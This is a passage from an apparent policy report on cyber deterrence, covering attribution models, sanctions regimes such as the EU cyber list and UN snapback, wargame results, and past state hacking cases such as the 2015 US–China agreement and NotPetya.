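The small state can now attack with less fear of punishment, and if it does, the allies will be less sure whom to blame when the large state attacks. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely if the large state attacked as if the small one did. The allies are then 92% sure that the large state is guilty, but if the small state triples its attacks, that figure drops back to 80%.

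The spiral has a limit in the model, because suspicion of a state depends on how active it is relative to the others. If every state doubles its attacks, each remains at least as suspect as before. But a victim cannot deal with its enemies one at a time. Baliga and colleagues criticise the American defence strategy of 2018 for concentrating on China and Russia, because other states can then attack and let suspicion fall on those two.

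They also consider an attacker that can imitate other states. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate aggressive states whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a clue pointing at such a state is especially convincing. North Korea was a good state for the Russian attackers at the Olympics to imitate because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. Other Russian hackers have used Iranian tools in the Middle East.

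### When better evidence backfires

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks does too, provided the victim can identify the newly detected attackers at least as well as those it already detected. But a victim can be better off missing an attack than detecting one it cannot confidently attribute, because the unattributed attack makes the evidence against everyone else less clear.

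Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example in which Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran. In each round, there is a one-third chance that only Israel can attack, a one-third chance that only Saudi Arabia can, and a one-third chance that neither can. Iran punishes a state only if it is more than 75% sure that state attacked. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of all attacks. Two-thirds of Israeli attacks produce evidence that suggests Israel. A third of Saudi attacks produce the same evidence, and another third produce evidence that points unmistakably to Saudi Arabia.

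Given the gains the paper assigns to each country, Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. When Iran sees the evidence suggesting Israel, there is a 76% chance (16 in 21) that Israel is guilty, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt is now more likely to come from Israel, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia, no longer deterred, attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks resemble Israeli ones, so Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt falls below 75% too. In the end Iran never retaliates and both countries always attack. The chance of an attack in any round rises from 43% to 67%, although Iran now misses fewer attacks.

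Even strictly better evidence can make attacks more likely. In another of the paper's examples, the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time after an attack that seems to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it after only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the snippet is missing, the United States suspects a false alarm and retaliates less often, so North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25% to 33%.

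These examples assume that the attacker knows how good the victim's evidence is. An improvement the attacker doesn't know about can only help the victim. The numbers in the examples were also chosen to show that an improvement can backfire, and they don't indicate how often this happens. The examples still suggest which tools the allies should want against AI-enabled attacks. A monitor that flags AI-written malware without indicating its origin could leave the allies with more unsolved cases and less confidence about who was responsible in the others. AI companies' logs that tie an intrusion to a particular account would improve both detection and identification.

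### Stronger and weaker penalties

In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the victim a more destructive way to retaliate always improves deterrence, because the victim keeps its old options and uses the new one only when it is confident enough about who attacked. Giving it a milder option can weaken deterrence, because a victim that is unsure who attacked may choose the mild response over a severe one.

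Suppose that half of the 60% chance of correct blame rests on clear evidence and half on murky evidence, and that all of the 20% chance of false blame comes from murky evidence. If the allies can only close their banks, a penalty worth 100, attacking adds 12 to the state's expected loss, as before, which is more than its gain of 10. Now suppose the allies can also make a diplomatic protest, worth 5, and use it instead whenever the evidence is murky. Clear evidence still adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9, but murky evidence adds only (0.3 − 0.2) × 5 = 0.5, even if they protest every time. The total of 9.5 is less than the gain, so the state attacks.

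The result about destructive weapons supports threatening war less than it seems to. The model assumes that the victim always wants to punish a state it knows is guilty. Allies who fear a war may not want to, and the first section showed that a larger penalty can deter less if the attacker doubts that the allies will impose it. The paper also leaves out other objections, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

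### Committing in advance

A government that has just been attacked can no longer prevent that attack, and it weighs the benefits of punishing against the risk of error. If it could commit to a response beforehand, it would also consider the attacks its threat would prevent. Baliga and colleagues show that a victim able to commit in this way should punish more often after at least some kinds of evidence, and that every attacker then attacks less.

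A victim that commits in advance to a retaliation policy can deter more attacks by punishing more often after strong evidence and less often after weaker evidence. In one example, a victim that cannot commit retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is strong or moderate. With commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence, and it suffers fewer attacks. When a threat deters attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false. If a country has ten real attacks and five false alarms a year, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the threat cuts the attacks to two and false alarms stay at five, 29% are real, and a government that punishes after every alarm will mostly punish innocent states.

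In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) propose that governments commit, through declarations, treaties and standing military orders, to retaliate more aggressively than they otherwise would when an attack is clearly attributable, and less aggressively when it is unclear who was responsible. In their hypothetical example, Iran steals American fighter-jet plans through a Chinese server, the United States retaliates against China, China causes blackouts around Washington, and the United States ends up firing missiles at a Chinese military computer facility.

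In the numerical example, the allies could promise never to act on murky evidence and become more reliable about acting on clear evidence, so that c rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in clear cases. An attacker's expected loss would then be 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, compared with 12 under the original policy, and an innocent state's would fall from 6 to 0. But if the promise does not raise c, the attacker's expected loss is only 9, and the promise would invite the attack.

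Baliga and colleagues would also direct the extra firmness at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, those whose attacks are easy to trace and who have much to lose. Deterring them leaves fewer other suspects when a state that is harder to deter attacks.

### Boasts and mistaken punishment

Governments can rarely prove how they could retaliate, because revealing a cyber weapon spoils it. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), a RAND working paper, examines whether threats that nobody can check still deter. In its model, the defender has either a high or a low ability to retaliate, knows which, and can freely claim either. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate.

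Defenders' claims can never be fully believable, because if they were, some defenders would always gain by lying. The claims can still carry some information. For one set of values, signalling modestly reduces the chance of an attack, from 77.2% to 71.5%.

When attribution is imperfect, no stable outcome in this model is free of attacks. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would treat every alarm as false and never retaliate, which would give the attacker a reason to attack. Advance commitment is meant to prevent this by making the allies act on clear evidence even when attacks are rare.

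Welburn and colleagues also find cases of what they call "anti-deterrence", in which a defender does better by encouraging attacks. In one, the chance of an attack rises from 26.0% to 72.9%, yet the defender's expected loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249, where an attack causes a loss of 1. The loss falls because the defender makes fewer mistaken retaliations and draws more attacks when it is best able to respond. The later journal version, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), keeps this result. But in that example a strong defender recovers 90% of the damage by retaliating correctly. That might be possible if retaliation stopped an intrusion in progress, but closing banks to the attacker cannot reverse deaths from cold.

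In their model, a wrongful penalty can also do less harm than a deserved one. This suggests that the allies could cheaply strengthen a pledge by promising to compensate any state they punish by mistake. If compensation reduced a wrongly punished state's loss from 100 to 50, then in the example with p = 0.6 and f = 0.2, attacking would add 0.3 × (60 − 10) = 15 to the state's expected loss, up from 12. The allies would have to be willing to admit mistakes, and a guilty state would claim to be innocent.

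### Deciding together

With twelve allies, the chances of right and wrong punishment also depend on how many have to agree. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition whose members vote on retaliation. Each member has some chance of voting to punish a guilty state and a smaller chance of voting to punish an innocent one. Suppose these are 80% and 30%, and that four members vote independently:

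| Votes needed | Chance of punishing a guilty state | Chance of punishing an innocent one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 97.3% | 34.8% |
| 3 of 4 | 81.9% | 8.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 41.0% | 0.8% |

Deterrence depends on the gap between the chance of punishing a guilty state and the chance of punishing an innocent one, and that gap is widest when three votes are needed. Aambø likewise found in simulations of four-member coalitions that a majority was usually the best threshold and that leaving the decision to one member was worst. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as a coalition grows. With the same voting chances, all twelve allies would agree to punish a guilty state only 7% of the time. At least seven of the twelve would agree to do so 98% of the time, and would agree to punish an innocent state 4% of the time.

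Those figures overstate the advantage of large coalitions, because real allies share intelligence. A single forged clue could mislead all twelve members, and twelve votes based on one intercepted message are not much better than one vote. Aambø acknowledges that independent voting is unrealistic. A majority vote helps only if some members have evidence of their own.

### What follows for a pledge

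None of these papers models a treaty, so applying them to the winter pledge requires inference. The most awkward implication is that outsiders can weaken the pledge even between states that signed it. If everyone expects an aggressive outsider to attack power grids, a signatory with a grudge against another signatory can attack and let suspicion fall on the outsider. Reputations are real evidence, so the allies cannot simply ignore them, but they can require proof specific to the operation before they punish anyone.

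An automatic penalty should follow only clear evidence of who was responsible, and the allies would need to define "clear" before any attack, perhaps as matching findings by several governments from separate sources. If the evidence were unclear, the pledge could commit them to investigate jointly and help the victim. Russian and Chinese officials might have less reason to fear such a pledge than one that punished on suspicion, but so would an attacker that could keep the evidence unclear.

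The pledge should also set a minimum penalty for clear cases. If the possible responses range from expelling a diplomat to closing the banks, allies worried about the cost will be tempted to do no more than expel a diplomat. Such a mild response is very harmful when it replaces the penalty meant to deter the attacker, though it does little harm when the allies would otherwise do nothing. Whether the allies would impose the minimum is a separate problem.

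### What the models leave out

The models treat attackers and defenders as separate states, though many governments are both. Baliga and colleagues point out that a victim might retaliate against the wrong state, which might then retaliate against someone else. They add that poor attribution could also stop this chain, if the wrongly punished state cannot tell who hit it. Their model leaves out negotiation, so an accused government cannot offer evidence of its innocence. It also treats the harm from a mistake as a fixed number, although that harm can grow as a conflict escalates.

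*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) modeled 1,000 variants of a state's cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Measures based on punishment, such as public warnings and offensive hacking, ranked among the best in some variants and among the worst in others, because they do nothing to limit the damage if the adversary attacks anyway. Restricting the adversary's access to the defender's market ranked first most often, because it both discourages attacks and makes them less harmful. The inputs came from published research and seven analysts, some of them junior, so the rankings partly reflect the analysts' guesses.

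War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* objects more broadly that cyberspace poorly suits models that rely on clear signals, visible capabilities and easily understood thresholds. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers know how well their victim can trace them, but real governments try to keep this secret. Nobody has measured p or f for a real state.

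## Which penalties could be agreed, and whether they would be carried out

The penalties in the winter pledge were closed banks and possible military action, but the allies could have chosen others. The first section showed that a harsher threat can be harder to believe. One reason is that the penalties that hurt a government most usually also do the most harm to the countries that impose them.

### The range of penalties

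| Penalty | Who can impose it | How soon | Cost to the punisher | How the target dodges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public blame | Any government, alone or with others | Days to months | Some exposure of intelligence sources | Denies the charge and makes its own |
| Indictment of hackers | Prosecutors whose law covers the attack | Months to years | Very little | Keeps suspects out of reach of extradition |
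| Sanctions on people and firms | Any government, though the EU needs all its members | Weeks to years | Little | Keeps money at home or works through new companies |
| Sanctions on a sector, such as oil or banking | Large economies, preferably together | Days if drafted beforehand, otherwise months | Lost trade and higher prices | Finds other buyers and banks, or pays middlemen |
| Export controls and loss of market access | Countries with scarce goods or large markets | Weeks to months | Lost sales and trade retaliation | Smuggles through third countries or makes substitutes |
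| Retaliation in kind | The few states with strong hacking units | Hours if access is ready, otherwise weeks | Spent tools and the risk of another attack | Hardens or disconnects its systems |
| Military force | States with forces in reach, where the law allows self-defence | Hours to weeks | Lives, money and the risk of a larger war | Relies on its own forces, especially nuclear weapons |

Governments often blame, indict and blacklist people because they give up little by doing so. Martin (2026), in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*, notes that US prosecutors announced charges in September against an alleged member of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic to knock them offline. The EU blacklisted the group in November. On the same day it listed 24 employees of a Moscow disinformation firm, 22 of whom Britain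 had already sanctioned. Sanctions from a second government close more banks and borders to them, but have little effect on those who keep no money abroad.

Sanctions on a whole sector do more harm, so the target works harder to get round them. According to the Council of the EU's *Closing loopholes* (2026), the EU sanctioned three people and nine organisations in October for bringing banned goods into Russia or helping it evade limits on energy sales and payments. The allies in the winter example would have to keep acting against evasion for as long as their penalty lasted. If the attacker moved its payments to a bank in a thirteenth country, the allies would have to threaten that bank too, and so quarrel with a country that had not attacked anyone.

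Retaliation in kind looks proportionate, but it is hard to prepare quickly. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three wargames in which senior American experts played cabinet members during a deadly cyberattack. When players in one game asked to retaliate against Russia by hacking, a cyber expert told them it would probably take weeks to prepare. Another player doubted it would hurt much, because Russians were used to services failing.

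### Threats that cost too much to carry out

The allies gain by threatening to close their banks to a state that might cause a blackout. Once the blackout has happened, carrying out the threat costs them money and cannot undo the harm, so their only remaining reason to do it is that it may deter other attackers. An attacker who foresees this may expect the allies to find an excuse not to act.

Thomas Schelling made this problem central to the study of deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a government can strengthen a threat by giving up some of its freedom to back down. One example in his *Arms and Influence* (1966) is the Western garrison in Berlin, which was far too small to stop a Soviet attack. But its soldiers would have died in an attack, and the American government could then hardly have stayed out of the war.

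An ally's decision to punish can be written as a rule, like the attacker's decision to attack. Let K be what the penalty costs the ally that imposes it, B what the ally gains by discouraging later attacks, and R what it loses in trust if it breaks its promise. It goes through with the penalty when

B + R > K

Suppose an ally would lose 8 by closing its banks to the attacker and gain 3 by discouraging later attacks. Without a promise, it does nothing. If it has signed a pledge and would lose 6 by breaking it, the gain and the avoided loss add up to 9, so it acts. The attacker can reverse this by threatening to cut off the ally's gas, which might raise K, the ally's loss from acting, to 12.

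Costs also differ from ally to ally. Suppose the closure costs eleven allies 2 each, but the attacker keeps most of its money in the twelfth, which would lose 20. If B + R is 9, the eleven close their banks and the twelfth does not, so most of the attacker's money is safe. The total cost of a closure by all twelve is 42. If they share it equally through a common fund, each pays 3.5, which is less than 9, so all twelve have reason to act. They would need to set up the fund before an attack, because afterwards the eleven could haggle over what they owed.

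The allies can raise R by making the promise public and specific, so that everyone can see when one of them breaks it. Harding argues that a strong response to the first attack after a new policy would help set the tone. The allies can also write the penalty into law, so that it takes effect automatically unless a government openly acts to stop it. Each of these methods also binds the allies when they are wrong about the culprit.

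### A promise that leaves the response open

NATO's Article 5 lets each member decide how to help a victim, which makes it suitable for attacks nobody foresaw. Members have strong reasons to protect the alliance's reputation because their own security depends on it, so R, the loss from openly refusing to help, is high.

A NATO member would lose much less by doing very little than by doing nothing, because even a token response satisfies the treaty. According to the European Leadership Network, a think tank, NATO does not seem to have seriously discussed which cyberattacks would trigger Article 5. In each of CSIS's wargames, someone suggested invoking it, and the players then had to debate whether the attack qualified.

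### How the EU lists a hacker

The European Union has agreed on the penalty itself. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks threatening the Union* (2019), people on its list may not enter the EU, and their assets there are frozen. Nobody may make money or other resources available to them. The Council, in which ministers of the 27 member governments meet, adds a name in four steps:

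1. A member government, or the EU's foreign policy chief, proposes the name and the grounds for listing it.
2. The ministers consider whether the attack came from outside the EU and had a "significant effect", or could have had one if it failed. They may look at the disruption, the number of people and countries affected, the money lost, the attacker's profit and the data stolen. The decision sets no minimum for any of these.
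3. All the governments have to agree.
4. The Council tells the person or organisation why it is on the list. If they object, the Council has to review the case.

The rules cover more than the law on force does, because they count unauthorised access to a computer system alone as a cyberattack. The dormant malware in the water utility could therefore lead to a listing if ministers thought its potential effect significant.

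The decision also states that listing someone does not amount to blaming a state, which each member can choose whether to do. This makes unanimity easier to reach, because a government on good terms with Moscow can agree to freeze a Russian officer's account without accusing Russia. But it also limits the penalty. If the EU applied these rules to the winter blackout, it could freeze the hackers' assets while the government that sent them kept full access to European banks.

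The Council adopted the rules in May 2019 and first used them in July 2020, against six people and three organisations. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that some cases took years. The Council sanctioned two people and an organisation in October 2020 for a 2015 attack on the German parliament, and three Russian officers in January 2025 for attacks on Estonia in 2020. It added nobody to the list between October 2020 and June 2024, although Russia invaded Ukraine during that period.

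They have moved faster since. By July 2026 the list held 27 people and 11 organisations, according to the Council of the EU's *Sanctions against cyber-attacks*, and NoName057(16) joined it in November. InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026) reports that the July round included Z-Pentest, a pro-Russian group that the EU blames for an attack on a Danish water company 19 months earlier, in December 2024. The EU and Britain coordinated cyber sanctions for the first time in that round. Eight countries outside the EU, including Albania and Iceland, have said they will follow the regime, according to The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026).

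The choice of targets has also broadened. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities* (2026) records that in March 2026 the EU sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company. The EU said attackers had used the company's products to break into more than 65,000 devices. In July it also sanctioned Media Land, a Russian company that rents out servers. Firms like these may have foreign customers and suppliers to lose, so sanctions can hurt them more than they hurt an army officer who never leaves Russia.

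A listing also lapses unless the ministers renew it, which they last did in May 2026 for one year. The default therefore favours the attacker, because every government must agree both to impose a penalty and to keep it.

### Penalties that return by themselves

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN lifted its sanctions on Iran. If Iran later cheated, Russia or China could have used its veto in the Security Council to block new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, got round this with a procedure known as snapback, under which the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

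*UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) explains how sanctions could return under the Iran nuclear deal. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions came back. A permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing the resolution, and permanent members that opposed the sanctions could not use their veto to stop this.

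France, Germany and Britain sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the fifteen Security Council members voted to continue the relief, which needed nine votes, and UN sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September. A month from accusation to penalty is very fast compared with the EU's record. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes snapback as a mechanism that "cannot be blocked".

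Enforcement could still be blocked, because the procedure protected the decision to restore sanctions, but keeping the panel of experts that monitored them needed an ordinary vote. Russia denied that the three European countries had any right to use the procedure. A year later, eleven Council members voted to renew the panel, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that both countries still maintain that the deal removed all UN measures against Iran.

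The allies in the winter example could use the same method without going through the UN. Each could pass a law closing its banks to a named attacker 30 days after the victim's notification, unless seven of the twelve allies voted to stop it. Suppose each ally has a 10% chance of opposing the penalty, independently of the others. If all twelve had to approve the penalty, it would go ahead only 28% of the time. If stopping it took seven votes, the allies would stop it about once in 20,000 cases. Real governments influence one another, so seven allies would be more likely to oppose it together than this estimate implies, but the difference between the two rules would remain large.

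A blackout is a harder case for snapback than Iran's nuclear programme, because inspectors had been measuring Iran's uranium and could report that it had exceeded the limit. To trigger snapback under the Iran deal, a participant only had to believe that a significant breach had occurred. Like any automatic penalty, a snapback for blackouts would need a stricter trigger, namely clear evidence of who was responsible.

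The method also works best against a state that has something to lose. Iran had sanctions relief that the UN could take away. Players in the CSIS games thought that further sanctions on Iran and Russia would add little, while sanctions on China would hurt the United States badly. The allies might do better to offer a heavily sanctioned state some relief first, with sanctions returning automatically if it attacks. This would also provide the assurance that an ordinary threat lacks, because the state would keep the relief as long as it did not attack.

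### How willing people are to retaliate

A pledge to respond with force is more believable if officials and voters see a cyberattack as comparable to a bombing. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the American public sees them that way, using nine versions of an attack on an American power plant (design presented in Schneider 2018). The versions combined three means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout). They then measured support for retaliatory air strikes.

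Kreps and Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans were considerably less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after an attack by other means, even when they judged the harm to be similar. A president who failed to bomb the state behind a blackout might therefore lose fairly little support at home, which would lower R. However, the experiment asked ordinary people about an imaginary attack, and a real blackout with televised funerals could change their minds.

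CSIS's three wargames put the question to people closer to government. At the end of each game, the researchers asked the players whether the United States was at war:

| Attacker | Attack | Deaths | Certainty about the attacker | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Opened the floodgates of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |
| China | Poisoned Chicago's water during a blockade of Taiwan | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
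| Russia | Cut off power in winter as it renewed its war in Ukraine | A handful | Very low | 6 of 10 |

The Russian attack closely resembles the winter blackout. Although six of the ten players said the country was at war, the group did not propose striking Russia. They discussed attacking Russian mercenaries in Africa, moving an aircraft carrier group and sending more troops to Poland, and one player opposed even moving forces as too risky. In the Iran game, players immediately called for military strikes, and some for regime change. Calling an attack "war" evidently did not commit these players to any particular penalty, which is a reason to specify the penalty in a pledge and leave the word out.

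Harding and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from three games. The deadliest attack came from the weakest adversary and had the clearest culprit, so the games cannot show which of these factors made the players aggressive. The China result is even harder to interpret, because players thought the blockade, the attack on military communications and the poisoning amounted to war only in combination. The researchers want to run 30 to 40 more games that vary one factor at a time, and to repeat them with allies. The games with allies would be more useful for testing a pledge, because only Americans have played so far.

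Other studies also suggest restraint. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes a game held that year with 125 players from 14 infrastructure sectors and several levels of government, in which attacks on civilian nuclear facilities were among the most likely to become a national security matter. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give governments a way out of a crisis without using military force.

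*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that looked at the attacker's side, using an online game called Tantalus that 1,090 people played in 394 groups. Players chose an action, saw any threats that other players had made against them, and could then change their minds. The researchers could therefore see which attacks players had planned and dropped, which is almost impossible in real life.

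When threatened, players in the game were as likely to drop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one. This is good evidence against the view that threats cannot work at all in cyberspace, although threats could be equally weak against both kinds of attack. Threats to respond with a cyberattack worked less well than nuclear threats. Players also made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack than a possible conventional one, as if they had accepted the cyberattack as unavoidable. Real leaders may behave differently, because players lose nothing when they are punished.

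AI has mainly been a player in these games. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China against an American team. When the team protected major transport hubs, the agent returned to attacking ports and also targeted logistics software and the IT firms that serve shipping companies. The game tested how an AI attacker picks targets, so it does little to predict whether governments would punish one. It does suggest that a pledge covering only power and water could push an attacker towards the private firms that those services and the military depend on.

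### The danger of a war by mistake

A promise to treat cyberattacks as acts of war could lead to a war over something that was not an attack, or to the punishment of a state that was not responsible. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that during a conventional war a nuclear-armed state could mistake spying on its computers for an attack on its nuclear forces, and feel pressure to use those forces before losing them. Harding's proposal that Washington assume a destructive purpose behind every attack on infrastructure would make a similar mistake more likely with power grids, since the intruder might only have been mapping the network.

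A third state could also exploit the promise. If two rivals have each promised to answer a lethal blackout with force, an enemy of both has a reason to cause a blackout in one country and leave clues that point to the other. The evidence might be confused, as it was in the Russian scenario in the CSIS games, where one security company blamed the Russian government and another blamed activists possibly in Romania. The restraint that Kreps and Schneider found offers some protection against such a deception, but a binding commitment to use force would remove that protection.

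The usual reply is that penalties can rise in steps. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* explains that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to design an American cyber strategy, tried to limit escalation from the start. Under a stepped pledge, the allies might spend the first month helping the victim, securing the evidence and inviting the accused government to answer. On day 30, they would close their banks to the accused state if enough governments had reached the same finding. They would keep military force out of the automatic penalties and decide on it separately, under the law of self-defence.

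With a waiting period, an attacker that expects to lose its bank access on day 30 will start moving its money on day 1. The allies could freeze the accounts immediately and release them if the evidence proved unsound, which would harm an innocent state much less than a missile strike would. But the freeze would be harder to justify legally than the closure. Waiting also does nothing to stop an ongoing attack, and a victim whose hospitals lose power every night may have to defend itself before the month is over.

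The penalties also have to escalate automatically. If each step needs a new vote, the allies can stop at a diplomatic protest, and a mild response that replaces the real penalty can weaken deterrence. A snapback clause would suit this purpose because the harsher penalty begins after 30 days unless a majority stops it.

A month's delay would do the most good during a military standoff, which is also when it is hardest to keep. If the blackout comes while two armies are already facing each other, as in the Taiwan scenario, commanders may treat it as the start of an invasion. The allies' agreed timetable would then matter only if the victim's military was also willing to wait for the evidence.

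## What punishment has achieved so far

Nobody has tested a pledge like the one in the winter example. The nearest evidence is how governments have responded to state hacking since 2015, and what the accused states did next.

| Act | Time taken to name a culprit | Penalty | What the accused state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese theft of American trade secrets, up to 2015 | Years | US charges in 2014, threat of sanctions in 2015 | Promised to stop. Break-ins fell, then returned |
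| Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Days for Ukraine, three to four years for Britain | EU sanctions and US charges in 2020 | Attacked the grid again in 2022 |
| NotPetya worm, 2017 | Nearly eight months | US sanctions in 2018, EU sanctions and US charges in 2020 | Attacked Georgia in 2019, but released no worm as damaging |
| Ransom attacks on American companies by gangs in Russia, 2021 | Days | Warning to Putin, with a list of 16 protected sectors | Arrested some hackers seven months later, then invaded Ukraine |
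| Viasat satellite network, 2022 | Eleven weeks | Joint accusation | Went on attacking Ukrainian networks |
| Volt Typhoon's hidden access, announced in 2023 | At least five years in some networks | Public exposure, loss of some equipment | Still had access to American infrastructure in 2026 |
| American water utilities, 2026 | About a week for officials to suspect Iran | Hard to separate from the war already under way | Reportedly moved on to power and telecommunications |

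### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole designs and business plans from American companies to help Chinese competitors. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of such thefts to a unit of the Chinese military. China's foreign ministry called the accusation irresponsible. A few months later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American spying, which made it harder for Washington to press its complaint.

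FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists the steps by which the Obama administration then raised the pressure. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese officers, the first time the United States had charged another government's staff with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorized officials to freeze foreign hackers' property, and by the end of August newspapers reported that officials had begun preparing sanctions on Chinese people and companies. On 16 September, nine days before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. By then Xi had sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

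Obama and Xi announced an agreement on 25 September. Under the terms set out in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give its companies an advantage. Each would answer the other's requests for help with investigations, senior officials would review those answers twice a year, and a hotline would handle disputes. The agreement contained no penalty, but Obama maintained the threat of sanctions separately. Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* reported that he did so with Xi standing beside him, asking whether actions would follow the words.

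China could obey this demand more easily than most. The agreement left both governments free to spy for political and military reasons, so Beijing gave up only part of what its hackers stole. The sanctions would have hit Chinese firms that did business abroad, and Beijing could see how to avoid them, an assurance that many threats lack. A sceptical commentary in The Cipher Brief complained that Beijing had escaped sanctions in return for a statement, and that security firms were already reporting fresh break-ins.

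The break-ins had become much rarer. FireEye examined 262 of them, 182 in the United States, by 72 groups that it linked to China. FCW reported in *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) that FireEye's count of active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters concluded in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that Beijing seemed to be keeping its promise. But Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, wrote in *Cyber Week in Review* (2016) that FireEye's figures did not prove the deal was working.

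The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The penalties could have, because prosecutors had charged the five officers that May. Hacking dipped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment. If so, the Chinese government could reduce at least some of the hacking when it wanted to.

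Two other explanations fit the same figures. Xi was reorganising the military and centralising its hacking units, and he was also cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. If some officers had been stealing secrets for companies on the side, the crackdown would have reduced break-ins without any American threat. FireEye credited a mixture of these reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and did not try to say how much each contributed.

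The other possibility is that the hacking became harder to see. Many specialists believe that commercial espionage moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and its contractors, who were more careful. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly on its customers' networks. It found no coordinated change of method among the 72 groups, but a handover to different people would not have changed the old groups' methods. One group that had relied on the same tools since 2009 replaced many of them after a report exposed the most common one in late 2014.

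Even the break-ins FireEye saw were hard to judge against the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups entered company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected files on navigation software, which could have served the Chinese military or a Chinese manufacturer. The agreement banned only theft intended to help companies, so Washington would have had to prove what the thieves meant to do with the files. A pledge that sets its threshold by the harm done would not require proof of intent.

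By late 2018 American officials had concluded that China had resumed its commercial hacking. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that November that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. In December prosecutors charged two men who, they said, had worked with the Ministry of State Security to break into firms that manage other companies' computers. The United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods that July, partly over stolen technology, so by then China faced a penalty whether or not it held back. But the charges also covered break-ins dating from 2014, so some of the hacking may never have stopped.

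The 2015 threat probably contributed to a real fall in one kind of hacking for perhaps two years. No later case in the table had as large an effect.

### Ukraine's power grid and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015, three months after the agreement, hackers opened the breakers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later they attacked a substation near Kyiv, and about a fifth of the city lost power for an hour. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the first attack. Britain did not publicly blame Russian military intelligence, the GRU, for the two blackouts until February 2020. The EU sanctioned the GRU unit behind them that July, and the United States charged six of its officers in October. Russia faced almost no penalty for more than four years after it first cut off Ukrainian civilians' heating and lights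 in midwinter.

The same unit, Sandworm, released the NotPetya worm in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread worldwide, stopping ships and drug factories, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and the White House promised "international consequences". A month later the US Treasury sanctioned the GRU and others. The GRU had been under US sanctions since December 2016 for interfering in that year's election, so L, the loss the new penalty caused, was close to zero.

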